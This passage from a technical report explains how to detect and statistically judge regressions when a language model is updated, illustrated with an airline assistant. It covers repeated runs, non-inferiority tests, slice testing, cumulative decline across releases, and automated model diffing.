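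The old model's low confidence only partly predicts which cases will flip. As a predictor, it scored 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on the HumanEval programming tasks. A tester who reran only the old model's low-confidence cases would miss many of the losses in code.

Those scores apply only when the tester already knows which answers the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the new model's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Low confidence suggests that the new model is wrong, but it can't show that the old one was right.

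Sheng and Lu also sent the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. In one update, this recovered 40% of the flips. But the old model also gets some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, and only one of the three highlighted cases had a clear net gain. That gain was 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three tasks, and the researchers had chosen the signal after seeing the results. Most of the signals also need model internals that commercial providers don't expose, so the airline can't use prediction in place of running labelled requests.

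### How much a single run misses

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well single runs identify changed answers. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature 0.7. For each question, *p* is the share of a model's ten answers that were correct.

To decide whether *p* had really changed, he adapted the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient's improvement exceeds the error of the questionnaire. The index is

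(*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub>) / *S*<sub>diff</sub>,

and a change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *S*<sub>diff</sub> combines the measurement errors of the two models. Each model's error is SD × √(1 − *r*), where SD is the spread of *p* across questions and *r* measures how closely scores from one half of the runs agree with scores from the other half. For the Llama pair, *S*<sub>diff</sub> was 0.085, so *p* had to move by more than 0.167. With ten runs, that means a difference of at least two correct answers.

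Cacioli then compared these classifications with single runs at temperature 0 for 1,997 of the questions. The table reconstructs the overlap from his counts.

| | Reliable change over ten runs | No reliable change | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Single run changed** | 246 | 83 | 329 |
| **Single run unchanged** | 179 | 1,489 | 1,668 |
| **Total** | 425 | 1,572 | 1,997 |

The single runs missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions, or 42%. They also flagged 83 questions that had not changed. The paper's summary misstates these as 25% of unchanged questions, when they were 25% of the 329 flagged questions and only 5% of the unchanged ones. A quarter of the airline's apparent flips might therefore be noise, and a larger number of real changes might be missing from its table.

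The index is itself too lenient for questions that a model answers inconsistently. Models answered most questions consistently, either always or almost always right or always or almost always wrong, which keeps the average measurement error low. But if both models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs would differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, and the index would classify each such difference as reliable.

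Larger shifts are harder to explain by chance. Among the reliably changed questions, the median shift in *p* was 0.50 for Llama and 0.90 for Qwen. For an unchanged question, chance would produce a shift of 0.50 or more at most about 4% of the time. So there were real shifts in both directions, even if the exact counts are doubtful. The paper gives two different totals for reliably changed Llama questions, 426 and 591.

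The losses were also in different subjects. Llama 3.1 lost more physics questions than it gained, and Qwen3 did the same in law, although both improved on average. The changes on individual questions were almost uncorrelated between the two pairs.

### One request, forty runs

Suppose the airline repeats a single refund request 20 times with each model. The old model picks the right tool in 18 runs and the new model in 11. If 90% and 55% are their true success rates, a single run of each would show a negative flip (old model right, new model wrong) with probability 0.90 × 0.45, or about 41%, so it would miss this large decline more often than not.

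Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 18 and 11 would be if both models had the same success rate. It does this by finding how often such a split would occur if the 40 runs, 29 of them correct, were divided at random into two groups of 20. Counting differences in either direction, the *p*-value is about 0.03.

That would be moderately strong evidence if the airline had chosen this request beforehand, but it is weak if the airline screened 600 requests and picked the worst. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, up to 18 unchanged requests would look at least this bad. The number would be lower because a request that both models always get right can't produce a false alarm.

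The airline could use a stricter threshold of 0.05 divided by 600, or about 0.00008, which would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But even if the incumbent succeeded in all 20 runs, the candidate would then have to fail at least 12 times to be flagged, so the test would miss most real declines.

It is better to spend the budget rerunning both models on the suspicious requests and judging only the new runs. If 18 unchanged requests had been flagged by chance in the first round, fewer than one would be expected to look as bad again. The new runs also give a fairer estimate of the decline, because the airline selected these requests using first-round results that were partly bad luck.

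### The incumbent against itself

To learn how many flips chance produces across the whole suite, the airline can run the old model twice and compare the two runs as if they came from different models. This comparison needs the same harness and scoring rules as the comparison between the old and new models.

Retraining a classifier with a new seed, as the earlier studies did, is a different control because it produces a model with different weights, and customers would notice its new errors. A self-comparison keeps the weights fixed and measures the variation customers already experience.

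The candidate may be more or less consistent than the incumbent, so it needs a self-comparison too. For one request, let *p* be the incumbent's chance of success and *q* the candidate's. Two independent runs of the incumbent disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the candidate with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run of each disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two self-comparisons from this leaves

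(*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>,

which is zero when the two models have the same chance of success.

The airline's two models disagreed on 54 requests. Suppose that, when each model was run twice, the incumbent disagreed with itself on 36 requests and the candidate on 32. The average is 34, which leaves 20 disagreements that chance does not explain. That could mean 20 requests switched completely, or 80 had their success rate move by 50 percentage points. Each count would vary by several between repetitions, so the airline should average over a few pairs of runs.

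Cacioli's study lacks this control. He checked his results by randomly exchanging version labels, apparently swapping all ten old answers to a question with all ten new ones. Such a swap reverses the direction of a change but keeps its size, so the check can test whether gains outnumber losses, but not whether the changes exceed what chance would produce. Another ten runs of Llama 3 would have shown how many "reliable" changes appear between a model and itself.

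Averages can look stable even when individual cases vary. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs. About 96% of its test cases were valid in each run, but the number of valid ones changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

If a language model scores the calls, the airline must also keep that model fixed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that grade essays. All five changed the severity of the grading by more than chance would explain, and four also changed how well the model agreed with human graders. A new judge could therefore produce flips even when the tool calls are identical.

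### More repeats or more requests

Repeats reduce only part of the uncertainty in the average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from testing a limited sample of questions. For a paired comparison of *n* requests with *K* runs of each model per request, the variance of the difference in success rates is

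(*V* + *N* / *K*) / *n*.

*V* is how much the true difference varies between requests, and *N* is the average prediction noise of the two models together. More repeats shrink only the *N* term, while more requests shrink both terms.

The self-comparison gives *V* ≈ 20/600, or 0.033, from the 20 unexplained disagreements, and *N* ≈ 34/600, or 0.057, from the 34 chance disagreements. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one, depends on the plan as follows.

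| Requests | Runs of each model per request | Total runs per model | Standard error, percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.2 |
| 600 | 5 | 3,000 | 0.9 |
| 600 | 20 | 12,000 | 0.8 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.5 |

With 3,000 runs, testing new requests makes the average more precise than repeating earlier ones. Even repeating 600 requests 20 times each gives a less precise average than running 3,000 different requests once. But new requests need labels, and if the staff time for labelling costs more than model runs, repeats are the cheaper way to gain some precision.

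Repeated runs matter more if the airline wants to know about particular requests, or if its 600 requests are a complete list of workflows it must protect rather than a sample. Cacioli suggests that three runs are enough for a reliability of 0.90, but that figure describes how well the runs separate easy questions from hard ones across a whole benchmark, not whether they can detect a change in one question. If the incumbent succeeded on a request in all three runs and the candidate failed in all three, the two-sided exact *p*-value would still be 0.10.

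It therefore makes sense to run a large set of requests once or a few times each, then do 20 or more new runs of each request whose results look suspicious and of the few where a failure would be serious.

### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

Repeats are still useful at temperature 0 because the way servers batch requests causes some variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on individual token probabilities was negligible near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026) similarly predicts that variation will remain only on the few items where a model gives two options nearly equal probability.

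Temperature 0 also hides how close a choice was, which is a bigger problem. Suppose a single token decides whether the model uses the policy search or the refund tool. If the probability of the search falls from 90% to 55%, the model still always searches at temperature 0 and the test shows no change, but if it falls from 55% to 45%, the model switches to always using the refund tool. Single runs at temperature 0 can therefore miss a large shift and exaggerate a small one. This is consistent with Cacioli's study, in which such runs missed 42% of changes.

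*GYROval* cites a similar warning from the researcher Miller. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, moving to temperature 0 raises the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. These values fit a model whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes 1 if it was above one half and 0 if it was below. Repeating the same questions can't reduce this variance.

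Customers also word the same request in different ways, and a choice that looks stable for one wording may not be stable for another. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* found that, at temperature 0, small changes to the prompts raised GPT-4o mini's ratio of distinct texts to runs from 24% to 57%.

The airline should test at the temperature its product uses. If the model picks the right tool only 55% of the time at that temperature, it will fail nearly half the customers who need that tool. Some models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature, so the airline can't choose a different one for testing.

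### When one lost request matters

A negative flip in one step doesn't always harm the final result. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines systems that retrieve passages and then have a language model answer a question from them. It replaced a keyword search, BM25, with three newer retrieval methods and looked at questions for which only BM25 had found a relevant passage. The answer went from right to wrong in 15% to 21% of these cases, compared with 1% to 7% in control samples.

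That is less reassuring than it sounds, because for most of the flips the answer was already wrong with the older search. The counts imply that only 79 of the 424 flips across the three methods were on questions the system had previously answered correctly, and 76 of those answers became wrong. A failed step often does little further damage in a system that was already failing. The airline's assistant picks the right tool for 90% of requests, so failures there could do much more damage.

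Whether a flip matters also depends on what the tool does. Looking up a booking instead of searching the policy may do no harm, but fixes in other cases don't make up for an unrequested refund. Some losses matter because people rely on a particular request. Cai and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that stops understanding a user's favourite way to ask about local traffic. For the airline, the request might be a standard message that its website sends to the assistant thousands of times a day.

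Xie and colleagues suggest compiling a set of critical cases. Before running the candidate, the airline can choose these requests by how serious a mistake would be, then plan to repeat each one many more times than the rest. If a request is handled correctly in all 20 runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate above 1% at the same confidence, the airline would need about 300 runs of that request without a mistake.

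## Statistical rules for accepting a candidate

In one run of 600 requests, the airline's current model succeeded on 90% and the new one on 89%. To decide whether to accept the new model, the airline needs a tolerance, which is the largest drop in the success rate it will accept, set before the test. Suppose it chose 2 percentage points. The measured drop is 1 point, but another 600 requests of the same kind could have given a different figure, so the airline also has to decide how to treat that uncertainty.

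### Three rules for one result

Let *d* be the measured difference (candidate minus incumbent), *σ* its standard error and *ε* the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules for accepting a candidate:

- **The estimated drop is within tolerance:** *d* ≥ −*ε*
- **No harm was detected:** *d* + *zσ* ≥ −*ε*
- **Non-inferiority was shown:** *d* − *zσ* ≥ −*ε*

For one-sided 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645. The second rule passes the candidate when the data are inconclusive, and fails it only if the lower confidence bound on the drop exceeds the tolerance. The third rule is a non-inferiority test, a method from drug trials, and passes the candidate only if the upper confidence bound on the drop is within the tolerance.

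When both models answer the same requests, the standard error depends mainly on the discordant pairs, the requests that one model got right and the other got wrong. With *b* gains and *c* losses among *n* requests, the textbook formula is

*σ* = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)<sup>2</sup> / *n*) / *n*.

The airline has 24 gains and 30 losses, so *σ* is √53.94 / 600, or 1.22 percentage points.

| Rule | Figure to compare with −2.0 points | Result |
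|---|---:|---|
| Estimated drop within tolerance | −1.0 | Pass |
| No harm detected | −1.0 + 2.0 = +1.0 | Pass |
| Non-inferiority shown | −1.0 − 2.0 = −3.0 | Fail |

The data are compatible with a gain of 1 point and with a loss of 3, so the airline has not shown whether the candidate is good enough. If the airline requires non-inferiority, it keeps the current model for now.

### Why "no significant regression" is not enough

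Many teams would skip the tolerance and ask whether the two scores differ significantly. The standard method for paired right-or-wrong results is McNemar's test. If the models were equally good, each discordant pair would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The test compares the imbalance with what tosses would produce:

(*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = −6 / √54 = −0.82.

The two-sided *p*-value is about 0.41, so two equally good models would show an imbalance at least this large about 41% of the time. An exact calculation based on fair coin tosses gives about 0.50. Both are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the airline could truthfully report that it found no significant regression.

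That report would give little information about how large the drop might be. McNemar's test ignores the 546 requests on which the models were both right or both wrong. If the same 54 discordant pairs had come from 60,000 requests, the *p*-value would still be 0.41, but the measured drop would be 0.01 points instead of 1 point. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* objects more generally that observing no effect is not a valid basis for claiming that two conditions agree. Its equivalence tests, with limits fixed in advance, were inconclusive for all three comparisons on a set of 198 questions.

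A large test can also show a statistically significant regression that is acceptable. With 10,000 requests and the same rates of gains and losses, the drop would still be 1 point, but the standard error would be 0.3. McNemar's test would give a *p*-value below 0.001, while the lower bound of −1.5 points would be within the 2-point tolerance. The airline would then know that the new model is slightly worse, but by an amount it had agreed to accept.

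### What noise does to each rule

A smaller test has a larger standard error. This makes the second rule easier to pass, because the airline adds *zσ* to the measured difference, and the third rule harder to pass, because the airline subtracts *zσ*. The following table shows the effect for tests of three sizes, calculated with a normal approximation, a 2-point tolerance and 9% of requests discordant, as in the airline's test.

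| Requests | Candidate 4 points worse passes "no harm detected" | Candidate 4 points worse passes non-inferiority | Equally good candidate passes non-inferiority |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | 80% | under 1% | 20% |
| 600 | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 2,400 | 5% | under 0.1% | 95% |

If an update is accepted whenever no harm is detected, a team that wants it released has an incentive to test less. A non-inferiority rule removes that incentive because the team must collect enough data to show that any harm is smaller than a set margin.

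Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in simulations. In each simulated case, the candidate scored either 0.2 above or 0.2 below the incumbent, and the tolerance was an average drop of 0.02. The harmful candidate's true average score fell by 0.022 on one slice and rose by 0.08 on every other slice. Each slice had 512 cases. The table shows the percentage of 20,000 trials in which each rule released this candidate.

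| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimated drop within tolerance | 41.2 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| No harm detected | 92.7 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Non-inferiority shown, exact test | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The second rule got worse with more slices because the simulated tester limited false alarms by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of slices, which also made real harm harder to detect.

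The harmful candidate's drop exceeded the tolerance by only 0.002. Releasing it would have harmed users little more than the tester had already accepted, so the 99.7% overstates the practical danger. But the rule would also have let larger drops through. With 32 slices, it blocked a candidate only if the measured drop in some slice reached about 0.046, so it would have missed a true drop of that size, more than twice the tolerance, about half the time.

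### How many requests are enough

The power of a test is the chance that a candidate passes when it deserves to. For an equally good candidate, the airline's test of 600 requests had a power of only about 50%. The number of requests needed for a chosen power is approximately

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)<sup>2</sup> *s*<sup>2</sup> / (*ε* + *D*)<sup>2</sup>.

Here *D* is the true difference, which is negative for a drop, so *ε* + *D* is its distance from the limit. *s*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the difference on a single request, which is roughly the share of discordant pairs. *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 for a 5% error rate and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for 80% power.

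| Design, with a 2-point tolerance | True drop | Cases needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both models on the same requests | 0 | about 1,390 pairs |
| Each model on its own requests | 0 | about 2,780 per model |
| Both models on the same requests | 1 point | about 5,560 pairs |

A true drop of 1 point halves the distance to the limit, so the test needs four times as many requests. An airline that expects a small loss therefore needs a much larger test than one that expects none, even though the small loss is acceptable.

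Pairing helps because requests that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and comparing the models on the same requests removes that shared difficulty. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared paired and unpaired designs for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The paired design needed fewer questions in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. Several common sample-size calculators are made for separate samples and give a number per group. Kotawala warns that multiplying this number by one minus the correlation between the models' results, to adjust for pairing, gives about half the sample size the test requires. In his example, it gave 515 instead of 1,028.

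These formulas rely on a normal approximation, which works badly when there are few discordant pairs. Suppose the airline tests 100 refund requests and the two models never differ in success. The textbook standard error is then zero, and the candidate would pass any tolerance, however small. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, derived a non-inferiority test that handles this case. When no pair is discordant, the number of requests must exceed

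*z*<sup>2</sup> (1 − *ε*) / *ε*,

which is 133 for a tolerance of 2 points. So 100 refund requests could never establish non-inferiority at that tolerance, even with identical results.

Tango also simulated 30 pairs in which the true drop was exactly at the tolerance of 10 points and every discordant pair was a loss. Two simpler tests wrongly accepted 18.7% of the time, compared with 4.4% for his test. With a tolerance of zero, his test becomes McNemar's. For the airline's full set of 600, which has many discordant pairs, Tango's test gives a statistic of 0.81, below the required 1.645 and almost the same as the simple formula gives.

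A tester who doesn't want to rely on any approximation can use Hoeffding's inequality. It assumes only that the requests are independent and that each paired difference lies between −1 and 1. The margin to subtract from the measured difference is then

√(2 ln(1/*α*) / *n*),

where *α* is the 5% error rate. For 600 requests this is 10 points, so the candidate would have to score 8 points better than the incumbent to pass. The margin shrinks to 2 points only at about 15,000 pairs, and an equally good candidate would then still fail about half the time. The price is so high because the inequality allows for the possibility that the models differ on every request, when in fact they differed on 9%.

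### Labelling only the disagreements

A larger test may mainly require more staff time for labelling. Balachandran (2026) observes in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that a request on which both models make the same choice adds nothing to the difference between their scores, whatever the right choice was. The true drop therefore can't exceed the rate at which the models disagree. If the airline runs both models on unlabelled requests and the disagreement rate is reliably below 2%, it can conclude that the candidate meets the tolerance without labelling any requests.

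The airline's candidate can't pass this way, because the models chose differently on at least 54 of 600 requests. But the airline could still have saved work by labelling only the requests where they differed. If the models also made different wrong choices on 12 requests, the airline would have needed 66 labels instead of 600.

Balachandran's procedure also lets the tester check the results as they arrive and stop once they are clear. With the ordinary tests above, an airline that keeps adding requests until the candidate passes will accept harmful candidates more than 5% of the time. He avoids this by using a wider interval that stays valid however often the tester looks. But the decision to label a request must not depend on its outcome, so the airline can't just add the requests that customers complained about.

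In replays of real pairs of models, 56% of the harmless updates passed without labels. Where labels were needed, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling every sampled case. Most of these updates were small changes to classifiers, such as retraining with a new random seed, and typically changed well under 1% of predictions. A new version of a commercial language model is likely to change far more. The guarantee also does not cover free text scored by a judge, because the score then depends on more than a simple choice.

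### Repeated runs and related requests

All these sample sizes count independent requests. If the airline runs its 600 requests five times with each model, it has 3,000 pairs of results, but its sample size is still 600 because repeated attempts at the same request are not independent.

Suppose the average difference over the five runs is again −1.0 point. Treating the 3,000 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.55 and a lower bound of −1.9, so the candidate passes. The correct standard error for 600 requests with five runs each is about 0.86. The lower bound is then −2.4, and the candidate fails.

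The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each request first and analyse the 600 averages. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, describe a more general one for clusters, groups of results that may resemble one another. For the difference between two success rates, it amounts to

*σ* = √( Σ<sub>clusters</sub> ( Σ<sub>cases</sub> (*x* − *d*) )<sup>2</sup> ) / *N*,

where *x* is the difference on one case and *N* is the total number of cases. The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring them. If the cases in a cluster all deviate in the same direction, their sum is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel. The method needs many clusters and assumes that no single one dominates.

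Clusters also arise when an airline includes 20 rewordings of one request in its suite, or takes several messages from one conversation. Their effect can be large. Kotawala compared the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with about 12,000 questions. Four pairs were too close to separate with 80% power when he treated the questions as independent, and six were when he treated questions from the same subject as related.

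### Requiring every slice to pass

The airline may want the candidate to stay within tolerance on each type of request as well as on average. If the rule requires the candidate to pass every one of these tests, the airline doesn't need to make each test stricter, even though more tests usually mean more errors.

A candidate is harmful if at least one slice has dropped beyond its tolerance. Such a candidate passes the test on that slice at most 5% of the time. Because it must also pass the tests on all the other slices to be released, its chance of release is at most 5%. This limit holds for any number of slices, regardless of how their results are related.

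Requiring every slice to pass can block a good candidate because of one unlucky slice. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with 512 cases per slice, a safe candidate that improved by 0.01 on every slice passed 96.0% of the time with one slice, 69.4% with eight and 23.9% with 32. With 2,048 cases per slice, it practically always passed. If the tester had added the unnecessary correction, the candidate would have passed none of the 20,000 trials with 32 slices of 512 cases.

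Those figures assume that chance variation is independent across slices. When the simulated slices shared all their chance variation, the safe candidate passed the 32-slice test 95.7% of the time. Real slices probably fall between these two cases, but a tester can't assume that they do.

Suppose the airline has one slice for each of its five tools and wants an equally good candidate to pass all five with 80% probability. The test on each slice then needs about 96% power, since 0.96⁵ is about 0.8. With a 2-point tolerance and 9% discordance, that takes about 2,530 requests per slice, or about 12,700 in total. A 5-point tolerance on each slice would reduce this to about 400 requests per slice. The airline could combine that with a 2-point tolerance on the average and use stricter limits only for refunds.

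The airline does need a correction if it wants to decide on each slice separately, for example by switching only the types of request that pass, because each decision is another chance for error. Balachandran divides the error rate by the number of slices in such cases.

### Choosing among many candidates

If there are several candidates and the airline will release any one that passes, a single lucky result is enough to cause a harmful release. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the tolerance, with 2,048 cases each. Testing each candidate at the usual 5% level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing that level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%.

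The simulated candidates had independent results. Versions of one model would tend to pass or fail together, so searching through them would probably inflate the error less, but few teams know by how much. The airline may also be testing more candidates than it realises. For example, one new model with 20 versions of the system prompt counts as 20 candidates if the airline picks whichever passes.

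Dividing the error rate makes each test harder to pass, so choosing the candidate beforehand is often better. The airline can pick the best prompt on its separate tuning cases and test only that one on the final set. It can also fix the order of the candidates in advance and test each at the full 5% level, stopping at the first failure. Testing in a fixed order needs no correction, but if the first candidate fails, the others are not tested.

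*TestPrism* (2026) describes a strict version of the first approach for changes to the strategy that a language model follows. After a search on development tasks, the method compares a single frozen challenger with the original strategy on 100 separate tasks. The challenger replaces the original only if it does better and a one-sided McNemar test gives a *p*-value of 0.05 or less. If it fails, the results must not guide another search on the same tasks. The paper's challenger passed with a *p*-value of 0.006.

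The last restriction is easy to break because engineers will want to read the failures and repair the prompt. The repaired version then needs new requests for its final test, unless the test was designed from the start to allow several attempts.

### Where the tolerance comes from

If a candidate fails with a lower bound of −3.0 points, an airline could make it pass by raising the tolerance to 3.1. To prevent this, the airline has to set the tolerance before the test and be able to justify it on grounds other than the result.

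The tolerance is usually based on the consequences of a drop. Suppose the assistant handles 50,000 requests a month and a wrong tool choice costs an average of 4 euros in staff time. A drop of 2 percentage points then means 1,000 more errors and 4,000 euros a month. The airline can compare this with the gains from switching, such as lower fees. For wrong refunds, which cost more and anger customers, the same reasoning gives a smaller tolerance. Hong and colleagues likewise say that the tolerance should be based on knowledge of the field, so that differences below it have no practical importance.

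In practice, the size of the test also influences the choice of margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points for comparing the accuracy of decision methods, fixed before the study and kept for every later comparison. It notes that the data could not have established a smaller margin, and advises users to choose a smaller one if a wrong action would have serious consequences for them. Knowing what a test can establish helps with planning, but it doesn't make a loss acceptable. If the airline can accept a loss of only half a point, it needs about 22,000 pairs, 16 times as many as for 2 points.

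When that isn't possible, the test is inconclusive. The airline can still switch to the candidate on other grounds, such as a trial with a small share of customers, but it shouldn't say the candidate passed the test.

### Tolerated drops over several releases

A tolerance that is reasonable for one update can be too generous for a series. If five updates each lower the airline assistant's true success rate by 1.5 points, each is within the 2-point tolerance, but together they lower the rate from 90% to 82.5%.

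Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it for medical software that changes after approval. They considered two simple policies. One compares each new version with the most recently approved version, which encourages progress but allows the baseline to slip a little each time. The other always compares with the first approved version, which prevents a long decline below the original but can permit a sudden loss of later improvements. If the first model scored 90% and the current one scores 95%, a policy that allows a 2-point drop from the first would accept a new model that scores 88%.

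In the simulations, performance regularly deteriorated under policies that did not control the error rate over the whole series of changes. Policies that did control it limited the decline and approved nearly as many useful changes. The simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same over time, which an airline can't assume about its customers.

The chance of wrongly accepting a candidate also grows with the number of updates. If ten candidates in a row are just beyond the tolerance and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Balachandran spreads a total error rate of 5% over all future updates. The first update gets 3.0%, and each later one gets that rate divided by the square of its number in the series, so the second gets 0.8% and the third 0.3%. He presents this as ruling out bio-creep, but it only limits the chance of accepting a drop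 larger than the tolerance, so ten real drops of 1.9 points could all pass correctly and still add up.

The airline also needs a limit on the total decline. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or capping the cumulative drop. For example, the airline might allow a drop of up to 2 points per update but no more than 3 points in total from its original model. The total is easy to measure only while the airline can still run the original. After the provider retires it, the airline has to add up the measured differences between successive versions, and the uncertainty grows with each one. If five comparisons of 1,400 requests each have a standard error of 0.8 points, their sum has a standard error of 1.8 points.

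### BRIDGE, a gate that demands improvement

In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) proposes a stricter acceptance rule for the different question of whether a measured gain is real. A team often tries many changes on its validation data and keeps the one with the highest score. That score is partly luck, so the apparent gain may vanish on new data. Sunaryono calls an accepted change a false improvement if it does no better than the old model on cases set aside for this check.

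BRIDGE divides the labelled cases into three parts. It selects the best change using two parts and tests the choice on the third, then repeats this until each part has served once as the test. It pools the three sets of test results and draws 20,000 random samples from them with replacement, a method known as the bootstrap, to see how much the gain varies. The team accepts the change only if

*Q*<sub>0.05</sub> > 0.005,

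where *Q*<sub>0.05</sub> is the value below which 5% of the resampled gains fall. So the pessimistic estimate must show an improvement of more than half a percentage point, whereas a non-inferiority test with a 2-point tolerance would accept a pessimistic estimate of −2 points.

When Sunaryono accepted every positive gain, 12.5% to 25.6% of the changes were false improvements across five collections of datasets. With BRIDGE, the share was 0% to 1.7%. On 11 datasets not used to develop BRIDGE, the share fell from 19.1% to 1.1%. False improvements were most common among small gains, making up 38% to 64% of changes that seemed to help by half a point or less, compared with at most 4% of those that seemed to help by more than 2 points.

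Accepting every positive gain is a weak baseline. Other rules that kept selection separate from testing had false-improvement rates of 0% to 3.0%, which suggests that this separation accounts for much of the benefit. Sunaryono says the bootstrap value is a decision score, not a confidence bound, because the resampling doesn't repeat the selection. The experiments used models for tabular data, such as patient records, rather than language models.

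BRIDGE would be the wrong rule for off-target behaviour even if it worked perfectly, because it requires improvement, and an update aimed at coding gives no reason to expect better handling of refunds. On the airline's 600 requests, an equally good candidate would meet the half-point threshold about 2% of the time, and more data would make that even rarer. BRIDGE is suited to testing the provider's claim that the update improved coding, but the airline's question calls for a non-inferiority test.

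A release decision can combine the two. Feng and colleagues define an acceptable change as one that is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a similar rule for a small model that trains repeatedly on tasks it has proposed. The new version must beat the old one in a paired test, and its accuracy on the test suites of all earlier releases may not fall by more than 5 points. A check that was not run counts as a failure. The 5-point limit applies to measured accuracy with no allowance for uncertainty, so a larger real drop could pass by chance on a small suite.

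### Falling back on the incumbent

Zhang and colleagues' procedure returns the existing model whenever the candidate fails. This makes a strict test workable, since the team always has a model that is no worse than the existing one. But if the test is too small, the team will keep the existing model however good the candidate is.

That happened in their only experiments with real data. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated each digit as a slice and allowed accuracy on each slice to drop by up to 3 points. In five runs, further training covered only the digits 0 to 4, which severely reduced accuracy on the rest. The researchers blended the old and new weights to find a better candidate, then tested the blend. In another five runs, the further training covered all ten digits, and average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The incumbent was kept in all ten runs.

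Each digit had only about 36 test cases, for which the Hoeffding margin is 41 points. A candidate would have needed a measured improvement of about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already right more than 90% of the time. Even a sharper test would have needed more cases, since by Tango's formula a tolerance of 3 points requires at least 88 per digit even if the two models never differ.

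The evidence that these rules work therefore comes mostly from proofs and simulations. The proofs depend on assumptions, and the simulations confirm that the procedures behave as calculated when the data meet them. Neither shows that a good language model update could pass a strict test on a realistic budget. Balachandran comes somewhat closer with 70 updates to Pythia, a family of small language models, but these models only classified text.

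The 5% guarantee limits how often a harmful candidate passes, but the share of released updates that are harmful can be higher. Suppose a provider offers 100 updates, half of them just beyond the tolerance and half harmless, and the test has 50% power. About 2.5 harmful and 25 harmless updates would pass, so about 9% of the released updates would be harmful. A larger test would lower that share by passing more harmless updates.

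The airline can fall back on the current model only until the provider retires it. If the candidate is still unproven by then, the airline has to choose among the available replacements. A test against the current model can at least show which types of request to send to staff after the switch.

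## Automated searches for changes nobody specified

An acceptance rule protects only behaviour that someone thought to test. The airline's suite checks tool selection, so a candidate that picks the right tools but promises customers compensation they aren't owed would pass. The training experiments produced side effects that no tester would have listed, such as a model that recommended whisky after learning to explain science like a rubber duck.

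Several research groups have built automated searches for changes nobody specified, an approach known as model diffing. A program compares text from two models, or how they process the same text, and lists possible differences in behaviour that may deserve their own tests.

### From grouped prompts to a checked statement

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that compares a model with a modified version of itself. The search first groups a large bank of prompts by meaning. A program converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then groups prompts with similar lists together.

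The researchers used three prompt banks. Persona contains statements that probe a chatbot's personality, already sorted into 135 categories such as agreeableness. BOLD contains sentence openings from Wikipedia, which the researchers sorted into 50 groups. They also sorted TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which invite common misconceptions, into 15 groups.

Both models answer the same prompts with the same decoding settings, so differences between their answers can't come from the topic. The researchers set aside some prompts in each group for checking. GPT-5 reads 20 of each model's answers to the remaining prompts and writes a description, at most 100 words long, of how the two models' answers differ. The researchers instruct it to look for differences in content rather than style.

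A second, cheaper model then checks the statement. It reads one held-out prompt and answer at a time, with no label showing which model wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. If the statement captures a real difference, the original model's answers should tend to score higher. The AUC measures this as the chance that a random answer from the original model scores above a random answer from the modified one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two models perfectly.

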